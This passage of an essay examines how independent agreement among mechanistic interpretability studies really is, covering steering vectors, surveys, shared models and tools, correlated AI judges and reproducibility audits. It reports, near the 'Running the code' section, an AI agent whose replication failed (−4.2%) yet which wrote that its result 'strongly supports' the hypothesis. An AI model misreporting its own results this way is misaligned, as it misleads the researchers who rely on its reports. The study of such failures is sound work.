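The level of description also matters under this definition. In the card example, the coset algorithm is a kind of matrix multiplication. Each shuffle can be written as a 3 × 3 table with a 1 wherever it sends a card from one position to another, and multiplying two tables gives the table for doing one shuffle after the other. A linear map converts these tables into the 2 × 2 matrices plus a constant. Sun and Toneva's measure is unaffected by linear changes, so it might not distinguish the two algorithms, even though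 they would still differ in what each neuron responds to. The two teams may therefore have disagreed less about the calculation than about how it is arranged across the network's neurons.

Similar behaviour is even weaker evidence that two directions are the same. In the earlier two-neuron example, the next layer responded only to the component along (0.8, −0.6), so adding any multiple of the perpendicular direction (0.6, 0.8) to a steering vector would not change its effect. The vector (6.8, 7.4) therefore has the same effect as (0.8, −0.6), although the cosine between them is only 0.1. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found that steering vectors for five traits in two real models could be changed in a similar way without changing their effect. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) found that,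 among vectors that affect how honestly a model explains its reasoning, those built by optimisation worked about as well as those built by averaging, although the cosines between them were no larger than 0.04.

So the low cosine in *Delta-Crosscoder* does not prove that the persona vector and the crosscoder's entry act through different mechanisms, and success at steering misalignment does not prove that the three teams found the same one. Li's removal experiment is more informative than either result, because two directions for the same mechanism should not have had opposite effects on the same model.

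### What exposed the differences

The findings in each case depended on something the early studies shared and therefore could not test. This was advice-style training data for emergent misalignment, a set of outputs that fitted both algorithms for the card shuffles, and the error score for induction heads. Researchers made progress by changing that shared element. Li and colleagues rewrote the data, Wu and colleagues demanded a proof, and Yin and Steinhardt measured a different ability. Another team using the original data or score would probably have agreed with the earlier ones.

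The original observations mostly held up. Directions control misalignment in several models, networks show coset structure, and induction heads copy. But re-examination narrowed the claims built on these observations, from a general cause to a cause in certain models, data or tasks. People re-examined these findings because they were prominent or already disputed, so we can't use the three cases to estimate how often a typical claim that several interpretability teams agree on would narrow in the same way.

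## Surveys of the field: shared assumptions, tools and incentives

In each of those three cases, someone had to read the papers closely to find out what the teams had in common. Nobody can do that for hundreds of papers, but surveys of the literature give a rough idea of how much interpretability researchers share.

Barez and colleagues recount that language researchers and vision researchers studied the insides of networks separately for years, sometimes with similar techniques, before coming together under the name "mechanistic interpretability". If a language paper and a vision paper from 2016 agree, they are therefore more likely to have reached their findings independently than two such papers today, when both groups read the same work and download the same code.

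Surveys also miss a lot of research. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes a search of Web of Science, a large database of academic papers. Searching for the field's name often returned work on mechanisms unrelated to neural networks, while a narrower search left out relevant papers. Much of the research appears on blogs and forums, which such databases don't list.

### Testing linearity and assuming it

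Lee and colleagues used Google Scholar to count papers containing the phrase "linear representation hypothesis". They found 2 new papers in 2022, 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. The 2025 papers made up almost three-quarters of the total to date.

The count measures how many papers use a phrase, so it includes papers that criticise the hypothesis and leaves out older studies that describe linear structure in other terms. In 2019, for example, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning used a linear probe to recover the distances between words in a sentence's grammatical tree. They chose a linear probe to keep it from learning grammar by itself, and were not defending a hypothesis about linearity.

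Lee and colleagues also sorted a smaller set of papers by how each uses the hypothesis. The totals below come from counting the entries in their list.

| Use of the hypothesis | Papers |
|---|---|
| Reports supporting examples | 11 |
| Reports counterexamples | 6 |
| Studies when it holds | 1 |
| Runs a statistical test of it | 2 |
| Assumes it in a theory | 5 |
| Assumes it to justify a method | 38 |

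Twenty papers test the hypothesis and 42 assume it, counting once the paper that makes both kinds of assumption. Two papers both test and assume it. The list has fewer than 70 papers, a small fraction of what the search found, and the ratio may be different in the rest.

A paper's assumption of linearity is not evidence for linearity, because its authors would have made the same assumption whether or not the hypothesis was true. The assumption therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and so do 42 such assumptions combined. Counting these papers can also count the same evidence several times. If one team finds a direction for sentiment, a second cites that result to justify a linear tool for studying refusals, and a third cites both, the three papers contain only one test of whether sentiment is linear.

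The results of such a paper can still be some evidence for the assumption if a method built on it could have failed but worked, as when Bello's translated steering vectors worked in a second model. The evidence is usually weak, because linear methods also work reasonably well on slightly curved representations. If a method would succeed 90% of the time on straight representations and 75% of the time on slightly curved ones, one success has a likelihood ratio of 1.2. Lee and colleagues point out that researchers who never try a non-linear method can't know whether it would have done better.

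Most of the papers that test linearity assume something more basic, that a network is made of features at all. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, call this a core working assumption of the field, though not a universal one. They also doubt that a network has a single correct breakdown into parts. A biologist can study an animal's organs, cells or molecules, and none of these is the only correct level. If the same is true of networks, teams that break a network down differently may all be right, and teams may agree on a breakdown because they wanted it for the same purpose. This is an argument from the philosophy of science, and nobody has polled researchers on what they believe.

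Shi and colleagues list five further assumptions that dictionary methods bring: features are directions, each feature has a single dimension, few features are active at once, each feature belongs to one layer, and only one dictionary fits the activations. Every study that interprets autoencoder entries as the model's own features relies on these assumptions, whichever laboratory runs it.

### A few models and a few libraries

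Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, took 184 papers from an earlier survey of interpretability and identified the largest open model each one studied. They rated the models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, on which guessing earns about 25%. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% studied no model that scored above 40%, even after much better open models had come out. They used the survey to introduce software for experiments on very large models, so they had a reason to stress the gap. Their data stop in 2024.

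Nobody seems to have published a count of how many papers depend on GPT-2 small, Pythia or Gemma. But of the 12 studies that Lee's survey lists as finding linear representations, eight used a version of Llama, and six of those used Llama 2. GPT-2 and Pythia models appear in two studies each. The evidence for linear representations in language models therefore comes largely from one family of models. Circuit research relies more on GPT-2 small, which Wang, Miller and Mahale all used for the same name-completion task.

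Research groups share tools partly because building them takes so much computing power. Shi and colleagues report that Gemma Scope, a public collection of over 400 sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Few groups have the resources to repeat that. A public collection lets outsiders check one another's results on the same material, but it also spreads any defect to everyone who uses it. The shared random seed in the Gemma collection might have done this.

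Researchers share software too. *nnterp* (2025) names three main libraries for experiments on a model's internals. TransformerLens rewrites each model in its own code so that all models have the same layout, NNsight wraps the existing code without changing it, and pyvene gives researchers a standard way to describe an intervention. A mistake in TransformerLens's version of a model could affect every study that used it, and repeating one of those studies with NNsight might reveal the mistake. Switching libraries would not reveal a defect in the model's published weights, because both libraries normally load them from Hugging Face.

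Published replications don't always make such a switch. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) reports a replication of an earlier study of how language models choose between a learned fact and a contradictory statement in the prompt. The team rewrote parts of the original code, ran it through TransformerLens on the original models, GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B, and then added Llama 3.1 8B. Rewriting the code could expose mistakes in the old scripts, and adding a model could show whether the finding was more general, but neither could expose a fault in TransformerLens. As with climate models that borrow code, the shared library is a reason to look for shared errors but doesn't prove that there are any.

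Outsiders can't repeat some of the most striking measurements because companies made them on models whose weights are secret. Shi and colleagues describe one such report, in which researchers isolated a small part of a concept's representation, accounting for about 6–7% of its variance. When they swapped that part for the corresponding part of another concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. When they swapped everything else instead, it did so in only 5%. If this is typical, a method can explain nearly all the variance in a model's activations and still miss what matters to its behaviour. Shi and colleagues know of no replication. Other groups can try the method on open models, but if they got a different result, they couldn't tell whether the method or the model was the cause.

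### From a few models to all of them

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what would justify expecting a circuit found in GPT-2 to appear in another model. A change in architecture, starting weights or training data might change the mechanisms a model learns. Psychologists face a similar problem when they study English speakers from rich Western countries and draw conclusions about everyone, but they know which population they should be sampling. Trott argues that interpretability researchers have no agreed idea of what a representative sample of language models would be.

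It is also unclear what counts as finding "the same" circuit twice. Trott suggests five ways parts of two models might correspond: they may do the same job, sit at a similar depth, appear at the same point in training, connect to the same kinds of neighbours, or occupy a similar region in the space of possible weights. A finding may carry over in one of these ways but not the others.

Trott tested this on attention heads that attend to the previous token (a word or piece of a word). The test used Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine versions of each size that differed only in their random seed. Trott examined each model at 16 stages of training. In nearly all of them, strong attention to the previous token appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation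 in the strongest head's attention to the previous token. The position of that head varied considerably more, especially between sizes.

This is good evidence that timing can generalise even when location doesn't, at least for a very simple behaviour. But the 36 models share a design and training text, so the effective number of sources is far below 36. Trott also measured where the heads attended, not what function they served. A comparable test across companies would be harder, because few of them publish models from partway through training.

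### Mistakes that AI labellers share

Language models write most descriptions of autoencoder entries and often grade those descriptions too. If different models make the same mistakes, two teams could agree on a wrong description even if they trained their dictionaries separately.

Models share mistakes on other tasks, as the panels of AI judges showed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question that both get wrong. If a question has three equally tempting wrong answers, unrelated mistakes would match a third of the time. The models' mistakes matched more often than unrelated mistakes would, and the correlation was substantially higher for accurate models and for models with the same developer or base architecture. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* adds that errors were especially correlated among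 the most accurate judges. In up to 28% of comparisons between two AI systems, a significant difference was no longer significant after the researchers accounted for the judges' shared errors.

Changing the kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, another kind of automatic grader. The two kinds agreed with each other more than with the reference labels. This held for decision models from two vendors, which is too small a sample to generalise to all decision models.

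None of these measurements covers the labelling of features, and nobody seems to have made one that does. Making one would require features whose meaning researchers already know, such as the position of a knight in a chess model. Until someone does, the most plausible assumption is that labellers share errors at roughly the rates found elsewhere. If so, a second language model's approval of a description adds some support, but less than approval from a second person with different habits would.

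### Claims that go further than their methods

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to examine how researchers word their findings. The model extracted 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, then graded each method and the wording of each claim on the same three-step ladder. Methods on the lowest step, such as probing, show that two things go together. Methods on the middle step, such as steering or patching, show what happens when researchers change something. The highest step covers what would have happened in a particular case, as well as claims that a mechanism is necessary or the only one.

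The wording was stronger than the method supported in 53.5% of claims. In 41.1% it was one step too high, such as describing "the circuit" for a task based on a patching study. In 12.4% it was two steps too high, such as concluding from a probing study that a model "encodes" something. The average rate of overstatement was 64% for papers on finding circuits and 35% for applied papers.

These percentages depend heavily on the grader. When seven AI models graded the same claims from the same instructions, the share they rated as overstated ranged from 34% to 66%. Claude Opus 4.5 itself gave 42% when it worked from a fixed prompt without human guidance. The two Anthropic models agreed more closely than any other pair on the method, the wording and the gap between the two, which fits the finding that models from one developer tend to err together. People checked 43 of the original claims against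 the papers, and 84% needed no correction.

The results also depend heavily on how the word "encodes" is graded. The grading instructions put it on the highest step, but a checklist at the end of the same paper lists "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim on the lowest step. Many researchers use "encodes" to mean only that a probe can read the information. When Joshi and colleagues reclassified the claims whose gap came solely from the word "the" or a conventional verb, the rate fell to 47%. They warn against treating any of these figures as a measure of how often findings are wrong.

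That warning seems right, but wording still affects how much agreement readers see. If a probing study and a patching study both conclude that a model "encodes" sentiment, they seem to confirm each other, even though the first tests whether the model forms a representation of sentiment and the second tests whether the model uses it.

The pilot's annotators looked for replications in citations, code repositories and forum posts, but Joshi and colleagues report no overall replication rate. They do mention a paper that claimed to have "fully" worked out a network's algorithm. Its methods could not establish that much, but several groups had replicated its findings. Overstated wording and unreliable results are different faults, and the pilot can't show how often they occur together.

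### Running the code

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) describe MechEvalAgent, a system that uses Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to read a project's report, run its code, try to reproduce its results and test whether the findings extend to new models or data. They applied it to 30 interpretability projects. People had written only ten of these. AI agents had produced the other 20, half of them attempts to replicate published work and half answers to open questions.

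More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one failure of coherence, such as a conclusion that didn't follow from the results. These figures make the projects sound worse than they were, because a project counted as failing if it missed a single item on a long checklist, and some items concerned missing software packages or repetitive code. Bai and colleagues also ran each evaluation three times and counted an item as passed only if it passed every time. If the system wrongly failed a sound item in 10% of runs, and its mistakes were independent, that item would fail overall 27% of the time.

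Some failures were serious. One human-written project reported tests of whether a model had really lost some knowledge, but the code for those tests was missing. In another project, an AI agent calculated a score from only the first 20 examples without saying so. The score was 0.66 on those examples and 0.72 on the full data.

In one of the AI replications, the agent repeated the search for the name-completion circuit. Its circuit scored −4.2%, slightly worse than nothing, but the agent wrote that the result "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that it remembered the published conclusion from its training data. This is a new way for agreement to arise, because an agent that already knows the expected answer can confirm a famous finding whatever its experiment shows. Anyone who reads only the agent's report will count a successful replication.

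One human expert reviewed each project using the same checklists. The experts found 87 problems, and MechEvalAgent found 67 of those plus 51 others. If all the problems were real and each side found them independently, the overlap would imply a total of about 153 (87 × 118 / 67), of which both sides missed about 15. The true total is probably higher, because some problems are easy for everyone to see. The experts were among the study's authors, but they rated the system's judgements highly. Its agreement with them fell from above 80% to about 45% when it couldn't run code, which is a strong reason to distrust reviews based on the text alone. The study included only ten human-written projects, too few to estimate how much of the published literature would fail.

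### Who gains from a positive result

There are plausible reasons to expect too many positive findings. Researchers build careers on publications, and a paper that finds a mechanism is easier to write than one that finds nothing. Barez and colleagues note that hopes for AI safety motivate many studies, and a funder who wants tools for controlling AI will probably prefer to hear that they work. Reviewers also have little time to look for mistakes. Bai and colleagues report that submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rose from 1,420 in 2013 to 21,575 in 2025. They also report that one of their own checks often took a person more than three hours for a human-written project.

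Nobody seems to have measured how funding or publication affects the results of interpretability research, but any effect could be large. Suppose a method reports a feature 80% of the time when it is there and 10% of the time when it isn't, so that a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 8. If researchers publish every positive result but only a tenth of the negative ones, about 98% of published studies will be positive when the feature is real and 53% when it isn't, so a published positive result has a likelihood ratio of only 1.9. If they publish half of the negative results, the ratio is 4.9.

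Researchers do publish negative results, including some against their own interests. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders had performed disappointingly at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Simple linear probes did better, especially on kinds of request missing from the training examples. The team gave autoencoder research a lower priority, although the company had paid for Gemma Scope. According to Shi and colleagues, Anthropic researchers judged that their method for tracing circuits gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects further failures, including a feature for refusing requests that researchers had found using chat conversations but that didn't carry over to ordinary web text.

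These reports show that the field doesn't suppress bad news. They are weaker evidence about how many negative results go unpublished, because they mostly concern popular methods, whose failures are newsworthy. A student who looks for a sarcasm direction in one model and doesn't find it has much less to publish. Lee's survey of the linear hypothesis lists 12 entries as evidence for linear representations and five for curved or otherwise non-linear ones, but only one for a search that found no representation. This is consistent with failed searches rarely being published, but it could also mean that searches rarely fail.

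The negative results in the Google DeepMind report count against sparse autoencoders as detectors of harmful requests, but not against linear representation, since a linear probe outperformed the autoencoders.

### When different motives help

Two groups with different goals can make the same mistake. A safety team trying to control a model and a neuroscience group trying to understand the brain may both train a sparse autoencoder on Gemma 2 and use the same language model to label its latents. If the autoencoder splits one feature into ten latents, both groups will report ten features.

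Different motives help when they lead people to run different tests. A company that needs to catch harmful requests has to handle requests unlike those in its training data, which a team that only wants to describe the model may never test. The Google DeepMind team found the weakness of its autoencoders this way. The lower rate of overstated claims in applied papers may have a similar cause, because a detector's users soon learn whether it works. It may also come from the grading, which penalises words such as "encodes" that engineers have less reason to use.

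Motives also matter when they affect how long researchers keep checking. Researchers who want a result tend to stop looking for errors once they have it, as may have happened with measurements of the speed of light. If one team hopes to find a direction and another hopes to show that there isn't one, they will stop at different points, so a result that both accept has been checked in two ways. This works only if the sceptical team's method could have found a curve, or nothing at all, instead of a direction.
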